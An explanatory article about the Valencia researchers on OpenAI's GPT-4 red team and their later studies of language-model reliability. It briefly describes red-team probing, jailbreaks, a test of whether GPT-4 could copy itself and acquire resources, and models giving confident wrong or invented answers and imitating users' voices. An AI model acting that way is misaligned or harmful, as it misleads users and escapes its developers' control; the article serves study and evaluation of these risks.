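# José Hernández-Orallo and the Valencia team in the GPT-4 red team: their part in the testing and what they said in public

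## What was the GPT-4 red team, and who from Valencia was on it?

GPT-4 is a large language model, the kind of AI system that runs chatbots such as ChatGPT. The American company OpenAI released it on 14 March 2023 (Fortune, 2023). In the months before the release, OpenAI gave a group of outside experts, called the red team, access to unfinished versions and asked them to look for faults and dangers. Five of them came from the Valencian Research Institute for Artificial Intelligence (VRAIN) at the Universitat Politècnica de València (UPV) in Spain: José Hernández-Orallo, Lexin Zhou, Wout Schellaert, Yael Moros and Cèsar Ferri.

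Both sides of the arrangement have published the names. The acknowledgements of OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the company's own account of the model's risks, contain the names of 41 testers, and all five are among them. VRAIN (2023) named the same five in a press release dated 22 April. OpenAI printed no affiliations beside the names, so the link to Valencia comes from the institute. (Moros signs research papers as Yael Moros-Daval.)

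Developers first train a large language model to predict the next word in a very large collection of internet text, then adjust it so that it answers requests in a way people find useful. For GPT-4, people wrote example answers for it to imitate and ranked several of its own answers to the same request from best to worst. OpenAI trained a second model to predict those rankings and used its scores to train GPT-4 to give answers that people preferred.

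This second stage changes how the model behaves more than what it is able to do. OpenAI acknowledged that the model retains a latent capacity to generate harmful content after the adjustment. A request phrased in an unexpected way may still produce such content, and the developer cannot list all such phrasings in advance, which is one reason to have outsiders test the model.

The term "red team" is older than language models, and OpenAI adopted an existing definition: a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in a plan, organisation or technical system, often by dedicated teams who think and act as an attacker would. In practice, the company used the term more loosely to include stress tests and boundary tests, which look for unusual cases where a system fails, whether or not anyone is attacking it. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that the label could confuse readers and wrote that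 it was working on clearer terminology. The looser meaning covers more of what the Valencia group does, because the group specialises in measuring what AI systems can and cannot do, and much of that work involves no attacker.

A system card is a document in which a developer describes a model's risks, the tests done and the safeguards added. It is called a system card because it also covers things outside the model, such as usage rules and monitoring for abuse. GPT-4's card covers twelve areas of risk, including weapons, privacy, cybersecurity, hallucination (false or unsupported content that a model presents as fact) and overreliance (trusting a model more than its accuracy warrants). OpenAI wrote the card itself and cautioned that it had chosen the examples to illustrate particular concerns, so they don't show how often a problem occurs.

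### How the testing ran

GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and OpenAI began recruiting external experts that month. External red teaming of new models was still new to the company. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), a white paper by OpenAI staff, dates its start to the launch of the image generator DALL-E 2 earlier in 2022. Before that, OpenAI had made only preliminary risk assessments, for the language model GPT-3 and the programming model Codex.

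OpenAI engaged more than 50 experts to test GPT-4, but the acknowledgements name only 41, and the company did not explain the difference. The five from Valencia make up about one in eight of the named testers and less than one in ten of the whole group.

OpenAI looked mainly for people with experience in these areas of risk: fairness, alignment research (how to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend), trust and safety work in industry, disinformation, chemistry, biological risks, cybersecurity, nuclear risks, economics, human-computer interaction, law, education and healthcare. It chose them based partly on problems seen in earlier models and partly on the uses people were showing interest in. Ahmad and colleagues later described the natural sciences, cybersecurity, and autonomous capabilities and power-seeking behaviour as priorities for GPT-4.

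OpenAI acknowledged that this selection was biased. Most participants had advanced degrees or industry experience, and they typically had ties to English-speaking Western countries such as the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. OpenAI thought its recruitment had probably favoured the risks that academics and AI companies already worry about. The Valencia team made the group somewhat more varied geographically but added little variety in professional background. For GPT-4o, a later model, OpenAI worked with more than 100 external testers from 29 countries, who spoke 45 languages between them.

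The version a tester used affects what their results mean. In the system card, OpenAI compared GPT-4-early, which it had trained to follow instructions but given only minimal safeguards, with GPT-4-launch, the version it prepared for release. The experts had access to early versions, including GPT-4-early, and later to versions with safeguards still in development, which OpenAI called precursors to GPT-4-launch. OpenAI left out the raw model, trained only to predict the next word, because the experts had found it hard to use effectively.

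Ahmad and colleagues write that testing a model without safeguards shows the developer the underlying risk and allows for unexpected findings, but those findings may be out of date once the safeguards are in place. Testing a nearly finished model is better for finding the risks that remain. If a GPT-4 tester reports alarming behavior, it may therefore have come from a version that the public never used.

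OpenAI ran the testing in rounds. It first guessed which areas carried the highest risk, had experts test them, added safeguards, and had the areas tested again. Many of these experts worked by hand, writing requests and judging the answers. OpenAI also built automated tests to measure how often successive versions of the model produced forbidden content, such as hate speech or advice on self-harm. On 10 March 2023, four days before the release, the company ran an internal adversarial test of GPT-4-launch.

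On 14 April, a month after the release, the Financial Times published *OpenAI's red team* (Murgia, 2023), which drew on interviews with more than a dozen of the testers, including Hernández-Orallo and Zhou. VRAIN put out its press release on 22 April. On 5 May, *¡Preparad@s!* (2023), an issue of UPV's research newsletter, carried the opening of an article by Zhou about the work.

### Why OpenAI turned to Valencia

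According to VRAIN, OpenAI researchers contacted the Valencia team and asked for help evaluating GPT-4 because the two groups worked on related questions. VRAIN said the team was chosen for its experience in evaluating AI and its earlier work with OpenAI, and Zhou gave the same two reasons in the UPV newsletter. Neither specified what the earlier work was. OpenAI did not explain in the system card why it had picked any individual tester, so this account comes only from the Valencia side.

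The first reason can be checked against the team's publications. A user who knows that an AI system scored 80 per cent on an exam still doesn't know which questions it got wrong, or whether it will cope with a task that was not in the exam. Hernández-Orallo has spent much of his career on this problem of evaluation, and by 2022 his group was applying that work to language models. His home page lists a 2021 paper on whether language models prefer simple explanations, as people often do, and a 2022 paper on how useful and safe a language model is when ordinary people write the requests. He was also one of the many co-authors of BIG-bench, a very large collection of test tasks for language models.

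The other four also published on AI evaluation in 2022, the year when OpenAI was recruiting. Zhou (2024), in *Curriculum Vitae*, lists a workshop paper from that year with Ferri, Schellaert, Hernández-Orallo and their colleague Fernando Martínez-Plumed on "assessors", small models that predict whether a large language model will get a given question right. A user could then withhold questions that the large model will probably get wrong. Moros, Zhou and Hernández-Orallo, with others, wrote another paper for the same workshop on how to classify the instruments that researchers use to evaluate AI.

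OpenAI did not include evaluation in the fields it listed, most of which are subjects in which a model might do harm. A chemist can judge whether GPT-4's instructions for making a compound would work, while a specialist in evaluation has methods for finding out where the model's competence ends and whether users can tell. This fits VRAIN's description of the team's task, which included GPT-4's capabilities and users' possible overconfidence in the model as well as its vulnerabilities.

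### The researchers, then and now

Hernández-Orallo was already established in the field. His book *The Measure of All Minds* (Cambridge University Press, 2017) treats the evaluation of natural and artificial intelligence as one subject. In the Financial Times, Murgia described him as a professor at VRAIN who worked on the evaluation and accuracy of AI software. An undated biography from the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) also lists him as a Senior Research Fellow at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge.

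His main base has since moved to Cambridge. Hernández-Orallo now describes himself as Director of Research at the Leverhulme Centre and a research professor at Cambridge, while remaining a professor at UPV on partial leave, so articles may call him either a Cambridge or a Valencia researcher. He also sits on the scientific panel of the EU AI Office, the European Commission's body for overseeing AI.

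During the testing, Zhou was a research assistant at VRAIN and was still finishing a degree in data science at UPV, with Hernández-Orallo as adviser. Murgia called Zhou a "junior researcher". Zhou then did a master's degree at Cambridge and, in early 2024, had a second red-teaming contract, this time with Meta AI. After a year at Microsoft Research, Zhou began a doctorate in computer science at Princeton University in September 2025 and still works on methods for evaluating language models.

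The five kept working together after GPT-4's release. In 2024, they and Martínez-Plumed published a study in the journal *Nature* on the reliability of language models, with Zhou as first author. The study was separate from the red-team exercise but covered some of the same concerns.

### Hours, pay and endorsement

Murgia reported that each expert spent between 10 and 40 hours testing the model over several months, and that most of those she interviewed were paid about $100 an hour. At that rate, a tester would have earned between $1,000 and $4,000.

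The range of hours describes the whole red team, not the Valencia team specifically. The rate applies to a majority of the interviewees, but the article does not identify which ones. Hernández-Orallo and Zhou were among the fourteen people on the newspaper's list of interviewees, so the rate may apply to either, both or neither of them. Schellaert, Moros and Ferri were not on the list.

Zhou's curriculum vitae also lists "Red Teaming Consultancy" for OpenAI as an independent contractor, from September 2022 to March 2023. The dates closely fit OpenAI's own timeline, in which recruitment began in August and the release came in mid-March. A consultancy contract would normally carry a fee, but Zhou gives no amount and no number of hours. Testers typically spent few hours on the work, so a seven-month contract does not imply seven months of work.

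VRAIN presented the exercise as a collaboration between its team and OpenAI, whereas Zhou lists it separately from the VRAIN post, as Zhou's own contract. These descriptions can both be true, since a company may approach a research group and then sign contracts with its members individually. Zhou's entry doesn't show whether OpenAI made the same arrangement with the other four.

Ahmad and colleagues give four purposes for outside testing: discovering new risks, stress-testing safeguards, adding specialist knowledge, and obtaining an independent assessment that reduces real or perceived conflicts of interest. A fee from the developer could weaken only the fourth, though an hourly rate for a few days' work is a modest sum and does not obviously reward a favourable verdict. The developer's control over access and over what it published probably limited the testers' independence more than the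 money did.

In the acknowledgements that list the testers, OpenAI wrote that taking part was "not an endorsement of the deployment plans of OpenAI" or of its policies. The list therefore shows who tested GPT-4, but not whether they thought it was ready for the public. The testers did not all share the same view. Many of those who spoke to Murgia considered the safety assessment rigorous, while Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety in the United States, wanted far more robust evaluations before anyone gave such systems free access to the internet. Hernández-Orallo also raised the question of internet access in his interview.

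## What did the Valencia team test, and what came of it?

VRAIN's press release is the main public account of what the five researchers did. VRAIN wrote that the team looked for risks and vulnerabilities as an attacker might, assessed what GPT-4 could do, and examined whether users might trust it too much. The work also helped show how GPT-4 improved on earlier models and whether it was developing in the desired direction. VRAIN gave no example of a question the team asked, a fault it found, or a change OpenAI made in response.

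The researchers have added little. Zhou lists the contract in a CV but does not describe the tasks. Schellaert, Moros and Ferri do not seem to have published accounts, and Hernández-Orallo's remarks in the Financial Times are about what such a system might do with internet access.

OpenAI's general practice gives some idea of what the work involved. Ahmad and colleagues write that the company usually asks testers to record their findings in a set format: the request and the model's answer, the type of problem, a rating of the risk, and the reasons for that rating. When the aim is to discover new risks, testers often get open-ended instructions. In some exercises they use a chat window, and in others they have programmatic access, which lets them send requests automatically. Programmatic access would have suited a group that specialises in measurement, because measuring how often an error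 happens can take hundreds of graded answers. VRAIN did not say which kind of access the team had.

VRAIN reported that the team's researchers highlighted how much performance had improved from GPT-3 to GPT-4 in only two years. They thought GPT-4 could change how people work by automating tedious tasks and leaving more time for challenging and enjoyable ones. In computing, they thought it could help with writing code, finding and correcting errors, documentation and cybersecurity, among other things. But they advised people to use it cautiously so as not to depend on it too much.

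The hopes and the warning are connected. A programmer who hands over the tedious work may also stop reading the result line by line.

### Why a more accurate model can lead to more missed errors

OpenAI discussed this problem in the system card under "overreliance". It argued that hallucinations can become more dangerous as a model becomes more truthful, because users who get correct answers on subjects they know begin to trust the model on subjects they don't, and check less. OpenAI also found GPT-4's mistakes more convincing than those of earlier models, partly because of its authoritative tone and partly because a false detail might appear among many accurate ones.

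To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a model gets 20 answers in 100 wrong, and a user checks 80 per cent of the answers and catches every error among them. The user misses four errors. A better model gets 10 wrong, but the user now trusts it and checks only 20 per cent, and so misses eight.

OpenAI measured two kinds of hallucination. In a closed-domain hallucination, a user tells the model to use only a given text, but the model adds something that isn't there, such as a new "fact" in the summary of an article. An open-domain hallucination is a confident false statement about the world that does not refer to any particular text. In OpenAI's internal tests, GPT-4-launch scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest version of GPT-3.5 at avoiding open-domain hallucinations and 29 points higher at avoiding closed-domain ones.

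Those are large improvements, but OpenAI did not give the underlying scores, so readers cannot tell how many errors remained. A 19-point gain could be a rise from 40 to 59 per cent or from 80 to 99 per cent, and the second model would be far safer to trust. OpenAI did give scores for TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common human falsehoods. Its work on hallucinations raised accuracy on that test from 30 per cent for an earlier version to around 60 per cent.

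OpenAI's remedies for overreliance included documentation, cautious wording in the model's answers, and advice to developers to explain the model's limits to users. OpenAI acknowledged that the cautious wording could backfire. Some of its early studies suggested that users may trust a model more because it sounds careful, but GPT-4 did not always identify its own limits. Users might also pay less attention to the caveats over time. The Valencia researchers later studied overreliance themselves. In UPV's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable* (2024), they reported that people often accept wrong answers to hard questions even when they are free to say they are not sure.

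### How a tester's work could change the model

According to Murgia, OpenAI used the testers' findings to retrain GPT-4 before the release. OpenAI said the experts' work helped it decide which automated tests to build and see which safeguards were most effective. It said it then used what it learned to get better at detecting people who misuse the model, to improve users' experience, for example by reducing the risk of overreliance, and to train the model to refuse harmful requests.

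Testers influenced the model most directly through the training data for refusals. OpenAI sorted requests into categories, including some that GPT-4 should refuse and some that it should answer. A separate GPT-4 classifier graded the model's responses against written rules that distinguished proper refusals from evasive ones and safe answers from forbidden content. OpenAI rewarded the model for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones, so that it could not do well by refusing everything.

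Most of this material came from requests by ordinary users who had consented. OpenAI added requests from the red teamers, AI-generated requests and requests from existing collections. A tester's request could therefore become an example used to train GPT-4 to refuse.

OpenAI reported that its overall safety work had cut the model's tendency to respond to requests for forbidden content by 82 per cent compared with GPT-3.5. It did not report how much of this reduction came from the red teamers' requests. Among the testers Murgia interviewed, those working on security found that the answers became considerably safer during the testing, but Roya Pakzad, who researches technology and human rights, still found overt stereotypes about marginalised communities in later versions.

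The work on hallucinations used different data. For open-domain errors, OpenAI collected ChatGPT answers that users had flagged as false. For closed-domain errors, it had GPT-4 list the hallucinations in an answer, rewrite the answer without them and check the new version, repeating this up to five times. OpenAI then added the pairs of original and corrected answers to the training data.

OpenAI did not mention the red team when it described either method, so there is no direct evidence that the Valencia researchers contributed to the 19- and 29-point gains, even though accuracy and users' trust are close to their speciality. Their work may still have influenced how seriously OpenAI took the problem, but neither side has said so.

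### How much can be credited to the Valencia team?

VRAIN wrote that the team's work helped to identify initial risks, motivate safety research, carry out iterative tests in key areas and reduce the risks in many of the areas identified. This closely follows the system card, in which OpenAI wrote that the testers as a whole had found "initial risks that motivated safety research and further iterative testing".

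OpenAI wrote that it had reduced the risks itself, using technical safeguards and enforcement of its rules, whereas VRAIN listed reducing the risks among the things the team had helped to do. OpenAI also wrote that many risks remained, which VRAIN left out. The passage in the press release is therefore weak evidence of what these five people achieved. It may be true, since they took part in an exercise that had these effects, but it doesn't show how much they contributed.

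OpenAI attributed most of the findings in the card to unnamed "red teamers". It did name the Alignment Research Center, which tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources, and Shane Jones, an engineer who reported an inconsistency in the model's refusals. The Valencia researchers appear only in the acknowledgements.

Some other testers described their work to the press, which makes their contributions easier to trace. Andrew White, a chemical engineer at the University of Rochester, told Murgia that he had connected GPT-4 to scientific papers and a directory of chemical manufacturers. OpenAI described a very similar chemistry test in the card without naming the tester. Pakzad compared the model's answers in English and Farsi and found a higher proportion of made-up names, numbers and events in Farsi. The Valencia team has published no comparable result from its work on GPT-4.

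VRAIN did not mention any tests in languages other than English, though these would have been an obvious contribution for a Spanish team to make. OpenAI acknowledged that it had designed and tested its safeguards mostly in English and from a US-centric point of view, and Zhou reports speaking Spanish, Catalan and Chinese as well as English.

VRAIN's account is probably most informative where it goes beyond OpenAI's summary, in describing the comparison with earlier models and the question of whether GPT-4 was developing in the right direction. Both fit the group's research. Their effect on the finished product would be hard to trace, because a judgement about a model's overall progress does not lead to a particular refusal or filter.

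### The limits of outside testing, and what OpenAI did later

OpenAI considered the red-team exercise very useful for understanding a new model, but wrote that it was "not a comprehensive evaluation of all possible risks". Recruitment was narrow and biased towards Western and academic concerns, which OpenAI thought had probably affected how the testers interpreted risks and probed the model's politics and values. GPT-4-launch remained vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are requests designed to get around a model's safeguards.

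Other developers' red-team exercises had similar weaknesses. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), a survey of industry cases and research, found that the purpose of these exercises was often vague and that developers differed widely in how they ran them, what they reported and what they did about the results. For GPT-4, OpenAI published a summary and selected examples, so outsiders can rarely tell which tester made a finding or what change to the model it led to.

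Aviv Ovadya, a GPT-4 tester from Harvard University's Berkman Klein Center, thought red teaming was too narrow even when done well. In a March 2023 Marketplace interview, *GPT-4 needs more robust testing, “red team” member says*, Ovadya argued that traditional red teaming mostly protects the system itself, while GPT-4 could also damage public institutions and people's trust in them. Ovadya proposed "violet teaming", which also defends those institutions, partly with the same technology. For example, tools could detect when someone was using a model for fraud or manipulation. Ovadya said the people building such tools should get access as far ahead of the public as possible. Ovadya saw little economic incentive for companies to slow down, and so thought these defences needed to be built quickly.

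Overreliance illustrates Ovadya's point, because even if OpenAI makes a model more accurate, it cannot make a hospital or a newspaper check the answers. OpenAI partly accepted this in the system card, where it wrote that reducing overreliance depends especially on the developers who build products with the model. Heather Frase of Georgetown University, who tested whether GPT-4 could help criminals, told Murgia that testing has to continue after release because systems behave differently in real use. Frase wanted a public register of incidents involving language models.

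OpenAI's later red-team exercises dealt with some of these criticisms. For GPT-4o, in 2024, the company recruited the larger and more international group mentioned earlier. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), ten people tested early versions of the model, 30 tested versions with the first safeguards, and 65 took part in each of the last two phases. In the final phase, they used the iPhone app, so they saw the model much as a customer would.

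It is also easier to see how findings led to safeguards for GPT-4o. During testing, the model occasionally imitated the user's voice, and OpenAI built a detector that ends the conversation when this happens. The company also used the red team's data to create several quantitative tests. Ahmad and colleagues recommend this practice in general, because developers can repeat the tests to check whether a problem returns in a later model.

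Red teaming has limits that more testers and better records do not remove. OpenAI pointed out in *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) that findings go out of date as models change, and that details of a new attack can help people misuse a model. It also expected that testers would need increasing knowledge to judge the answers of more capable models. An expert who can't tell whether an answer is right is in much the same position as the overconfident user the Valencia team was asked to consider.

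By July 2026, OpenAI was using an AI system to search for weaknesses alongside human and third-party testers. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) explains that human testing alone was too slow to keep pace with the company's models. Automation helps most where a computer can recognise a failure, such as when a model obeys a malicious instruction. It helps less with overreliance, because checking whether people notice a wrong answer still requires studies with people.

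## What have the Valencia researchers said about how reliable language models are?

The Valencia researchers' main public claim is that people cannot tell where a language model will fail. Hernández-Orallo told UPV, for example, that models can solve several doctoral-level mathematical problems and still get a simple addition wrong.

Most of their evidence comes from their September 2024 study in *Nature*, *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*. The researchers used "reliable" to mean how well a person can count on a model to be right where they expect it to be. A model can therefore become less reliable even as it answers more questions correctly, as larger models generally do.

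### How accuracy can rise while reliability falls

In *Let's Talk AI with José Hernández-Orallo*, an interview with Steffen from before the study came out, Hernández-Orallo said that nobody can do every addition, because some have too many digits to finish. But the number of digits is a rough guide to difficulty, despite long but easy exceptions such as 11111 plus 22222. If someone can add numbers of up to five digits in ten seconds, other people can predict fairly well which sums that person will get right.

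In an invented example, two systems take a test of 50 short sums and 50 long ones. System A gets all the short sums right and all the long ones wrong. System B gets 46 of the short sums and 34 of the long ones right. B is more accurate, with 80 correct answers to A's 50. But a user who knows A's limit can give it only the short sums, do the long ones with a calculator and make no mistakes. If the user does the same with B, four of the short sums will be wrong, and the user will have had no reason to check them.

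System B is still the better choice for someone who checks every answer or can tolerate a few mistakes. Its weakness matters most when answers are hard to check and mistakes have serious consequences.

### What the 2024 study found

The researchers tested three families of models: OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA, and BLOOM, an open model from the scientific community. They compared early versions with later ones that were larger or better adapted to following instructions. The GPT models ranged from ada, a small version of GPT-3, to GPT-4. According to Engadget's *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit...*, the team gave each model thousands of questions on arithmetic, anagrams, geography and science, along with tasks such as alphabetizing a list. The team ranked the questions by how difficult people think they are.

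The team used this ranking to measure difficulty concordance, the degree to which a model's errors fall on the questions that people find hard. Models made more errors on harder questions but also made some on easy ones. Moros told UPV that there was therefore no "safe zone" in which people could trust the models to work perfectly. Martínez-Plumed added that the newest models had improved mainly on hard tasks, not easy ones. By this account, users who saw models succeed at hard questions had more reason to trust them on easy ones, where the models were no worse than before but still made mistakes.

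In 2022, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, predicted that "maybe over time that discrepancy will diminish". UPV presented the study as evidence that it had not diminished. But Sutskever gave no date and said only "maybe", so results from models released by 2023 could not disprove his prediction.

The team also measured task avoidance, or declining or evading a question. The older models did this often, while the newer ones answered nearly everything. "And that means more correct, but also more incorrect," Hernández-Orallo told *Nature*'s news service, as Engadget reported. In the addition example, if System A declined the long sums instead of guessing, it would give 50 right answers and no wrong ones, while B would give 80 right and 20 wrong.

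Zhou told UPV that the models did not hold back from answering more often as questions got harder, whereas people tend to. In IBM's *Large(r) language models*, Zhou said the bigger problem was that newer models give wrong answers confidently.

Some of the older models' avoidance was probably accidental. In a later paper, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) noted that early models such as Davinci frequently repeat a question instead of solving it. Repeating the question does not mislead the user, but it does not show that the model has recognised its own limits either. Avoidance therefore declined partly because newer models no longer had this defect.

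The results were more favourable to newer models on prompting stability, which is how consistently a model succeeds when a question is reworded. Larger models that had been adjusted more after their initial training tended to be more stable, though some sensitivity to wording remained. Ferri warned that a wording that works well on complex tasks may produce wrong answers on simple ones. Because stability had improved, the study's case that reliability had declined rests mostly on its findings about difficulty and avoidance.

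The researchers also asked volunteers to judge whether the models' answers were correct. The volunteers typically accepted between 10 and 40 per cent of the wrong answers, depending on the task and its difficulty. Hernández-Orallo concluded, "Humans are not able to supervise these models." His conclusion goes further than the results, because the volunteers did not accept most of the wrong answers. But even a 10 per cent rate would be a serious problem in a hospital, where accepting a wrong answer could harm patients.

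### Who should do the checking?

Schellaert told UPV that user supervision was not the solution and called for a fundamental change in how developers design general-purpose AI, especially for high-risk uses.

Hernández-Orallo had told Barbara Steffen something similar. People who trust AI too little use it less than they should, but he thought too much trust was more dangerous and said it was "better for people to distrust systems rather than overtrust them". Ideally, users would know exactly where a system is reliable, but someone who sees ChatGPT write a mathematical proof as a poem does not expect it to fail at adding five numbers.

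Steffen suggested teaching users to be sceptical. Hernández-Orallo replied that "we cannot give all this responsibility to the user". People do learn the limits of a simple digital assistant, though it takes effort. With ChatGPT, they would need a far more complicated picture of what the system can do, and would often have to know more than it does, in which case it would not be very useful to them. Hernández-Orallo preferred to have an assessor, of the kind the group was already studying in 2022, warn users of likely failures.

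A simpler remedy is for the model itself to decline to answer, as Hernández-Orallo recommended in a Wall Street Journal article by Ben Fritz about chatbots that make up answers. Al-Sibai reported his remarks for the technology site Futurism in *Even the Most Advanced AI Has a Problem*. Hernández-Orallo explained that models hallucinate because a model that doesn't guess has no chance of succeeding. Students have the same incentive to guess in an exam that doesn't deduct marks for wrong answers.

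Fritz asked several chatbots for the name of Fritz's spouse, which is hard to find online. Their answers included a tennis influencer, a writer Fritz had never met and an unknown person from Iowa. Only Anthropic's Claude answered that it did not know. Hernández-Orallo said that a person who responds to a difficult question with "I cannot answer" builds trust, and that developers were not following this common-sense advice.

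Getting models to decline more questions has drawbacks. Al-Sibai described work by Roi Cohen and Konstantin Dobler, doctoral candidates at Germany's Hasso Plattner Institute, who trained models to express uncertainty. Their models seemed more accurate when they answered, but sometimes responded "I don't know" to questions they could have answered. Engadget doubted that companies would want chatbots to decline more often, since customers might see them as less advanced and use them less.

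### Objections to the study, and the authors' reply

When the study came out, Science Media Centre Spain's *Worsens the reliability of large language models, such as generative AI* (2024) collected reactions from four experts based in Spain. All took the findings seriously, but three pointed to weaknesses.

The study's most important limitation was the age of the models. Pablo Haya, a computational linguist at the Autonomous University of Madrid, noted that *Nature* had received the paper in June 2023 and published it more than a year later. By then OpenAI had released GPT-4o and o1. Haya thought the conclusions would probably apply to GPT-4o, which used a similar technical approach to GPT-4, but not necessarily to o1. OpenAI had trained o1 to reason step by step before answering, which might help with the kinds of problem in the study. Haya tried some of the paper's examples on o1-preview,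 an early version, and found that it did significantly better where GPT-4 had failed.

Andreas Kaltenbrunner of the Open University of Catalonia also regretted that the study did not include o1, and he questioned its choice of tasks. He argued that anagrams, additions and questions about places are particularly hard for language models, and that few people use chatbots for them. Josep Curto, from the same university, pointed out that the human participants were not experts in the field. But he defended the decision to fix a list of models, because new ones appeared every week and a study of this kind could not otherwise be finished.

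The objection about tasks limits how far the error rates apply to everyday use. It does less to weaken the argument about trust, because the researchers were worried about users who don't know that anagrams are hard for a language model.

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues replied about the newer models with an online document of dozens of examples from o1-preview, o1-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. They reported that all four models showed the same three problems. For instance, o1-preview unscrambled 19 letters into "electroluminescence", but when given "myyum" it answered "mummy" instead of "yummy". On some of the hardest questions, the o1 models worked for more than 100 seconds and then gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer.

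The authors called these examples anecdotal. The examples show that the problems still existed, but not how common they were. To test avoidance, the authors took questions from the hardest 1 per cent in each subject, where errors are most likely. So Haya's observation may also be right, since o1 could make far fewer mistakes than GPT-4 and still make some that a user would not expect.

### Does the pattern still hold?

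GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the 2024 results show how models behaved then. Later studies of parts of the same problem have had mixed results.

Small changes to a request still affected how reliably models followed instructions at the end of 2025. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) compares ordinary accuracy with a stricter score that requires consistent success across ten closely related requests. On instructions about the number of words in an answer, OpenAI's GPT-5 dropped from 96 per cent on the ordinary score to 88 on the stricter one, and Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model, dropped from 83.1 per cent to 40. The difference between the models suggests that stronger models have become much steadier, although even GPT-5 was less dependable than its ordinary score suggested.

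Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a study in which chatbots judged their own answers poorly. The researchers found this by asking about future events, such as who would win the next Academy Awards, and about what a hand-drawn picture was meant to show. One of them, Danny Oppenheimer, said that a chatbot asked for the population of London would have searched the web, given a perfect answer and accurately estimated its confidence. Access to search can therefore solve the problem for simple facts, but not for questions whose answers can't be looked up.

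*Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* provides some evidence against the 2024 pattern. It reports near-perfect accuracy on structured questions, with errors concentrated in questions that required probabilistic reasoning or involved changing scientific knowledge. That is closer to the "safe zone" that Moros said was missing. The researchers cautioned that success on a multiple-choice test is not the same as reliability in a clinic. Different models also made identical errors on the hardest questions, so a doctor who checked one chatbot's answer with another might miss the mistake.

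A model can also be unreliable from one attempt to the next. In *Beyond accuracy*, researchers ran twelve models three times each on a medical assessment task. Most were highly accurate when they completed it, but several that did very well on one run failed outright on another, so a user could not have predicted the failure from a single successful run.

None of these studies repeats the Valencia team's test on newer models, so their results can't be compared directly with those from 2024. They suggest that models have become considerably more reliable on easy, well-structured questions, but that overconfidence and inconsistency have been harder to remove.

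### ADeLe, a method for predicting failures

In 2026, *Nature* published another paper with Zhou as first author and Hernández-Orallo, Moros and Martínez-Plumed among the co-authors. It presents ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels", a method for predicting whether a language model will succeed at a new task. A preliminary version, *General Scales*, came out in March 2025.

ADeLe first measures what a question demands, using 18 scales that include logical reasoning, knowledge of the natural sciences, attention, and understanding what other people believe. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more. A puzzle about where a child will look for a marble that someone has moved might score 4 for understanding other people and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A language model assigns the scores by following written instructions, and the researchers checked its scores against human judgements.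 They applied the scales to 16,108 questions from 20 existing benchmarks (standard sets of test questions).

The researchers then run a model on those questions. They define its ability on each scale as the level at which it succeeds half the time. They can then compare these abilities with a question's demands to predict whether the model will succeed. In an example from Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The method predicts that the model will fail and attributes the failure to the second scale, where the question demands 4 and the model's ability is only 2.

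Two of the 18 scales deal with features that make a question harder or easier without changing the skill it requires. An unusual question is harder because the model is less likely to have seen something similar in training. An exercise with ten additions is harder than one with a single addition because the model has more chances to make a mistake.

To make more precise predictions, the researchers trained an assessor on the demand scores and on a record of which questions each model had answered correctly. They also gave it a measure of how easy each answer was to guess, since a model can get a multiple-choice question right by luck. Training the assessor took four seconds on a laptop processor, while adapting a language model to make the same predictions from the text of the question took 300 hours on a specialised chip.

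Martínez-Plumed said in the UPV press release *ADeLe predicts the success of AI*, published on AlphaGalileo, that the ADeLe method could predict AI models' success on new tasks "with around 90% accuracy". The Microsoft Research article *ADeLe* gives a figure of about 88 per cent for models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B.

These figures probably come from AUROC, a score that is easy to mistake for the percentage of correct predictions. In the 2025 version, the researchers reported an AUROC of 0.88 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for the Llama model. AUROC measures how often the assessor gives a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong, when one of each is picked at random. A score of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 is perfect.

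A high percentage of correct predictions can be easy to achieve. OpenAI's o1 answered 84 per cent of the questions correctly, so anyone who always predicted success would have been right 84 per cent of the time but would have scored only 0.5 on AUROC.

The 2025 scores also depended on how unfamiliar the questions were:

| Model | New questions from familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
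| GPT-4o | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| o1 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Average of 15 models, weighted by accuracy | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |

The 0.88 for GPT-4o therefore applies to familiar tasks, whereas the press release referred to new ones. The assessor still outperformed the alternatives on new benchmarks, where the adapted language model averaged 0.69. Its estimates were also well calibrated. On average, the predicted chances of success differed from the actual success rates by about one percentage point on familiar tasks and four on new benchmarks.

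The drop for o1 is a concern because the failures of reasoning models are now the hardest to anticipate. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues attributed the drop mainly to a lack of variety in the test questions and a shortage of very hard ones. Even at level 5, the best models succeeded fairly often, so the assessor had few failures to learn from. The researchers proposed adding further scales for questions above that level, and these scales will be needed more as models improve.

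ADeLe may also explain some of the confusion about what models can do. Microsoft reported that the same model can score above 90 per cent on one test of "reasoning" and below 15 per cent on another, because the second is much more demanding. Measuring the demands separately can make behaviour that looks erratic to a user more predictable. Few users could do this themselves, so the method would help them most if developers built its warnings into their products.

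The 2025 version covered only text, not images or robotics, and had few questions that required a model to interact with its surroundings. It also measured what models can do, not what they tend to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) addresses how to measure these tendencies, which affect whether a capable model behaves safely.

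## What has Hernández-Orallo said about the risks of AI?

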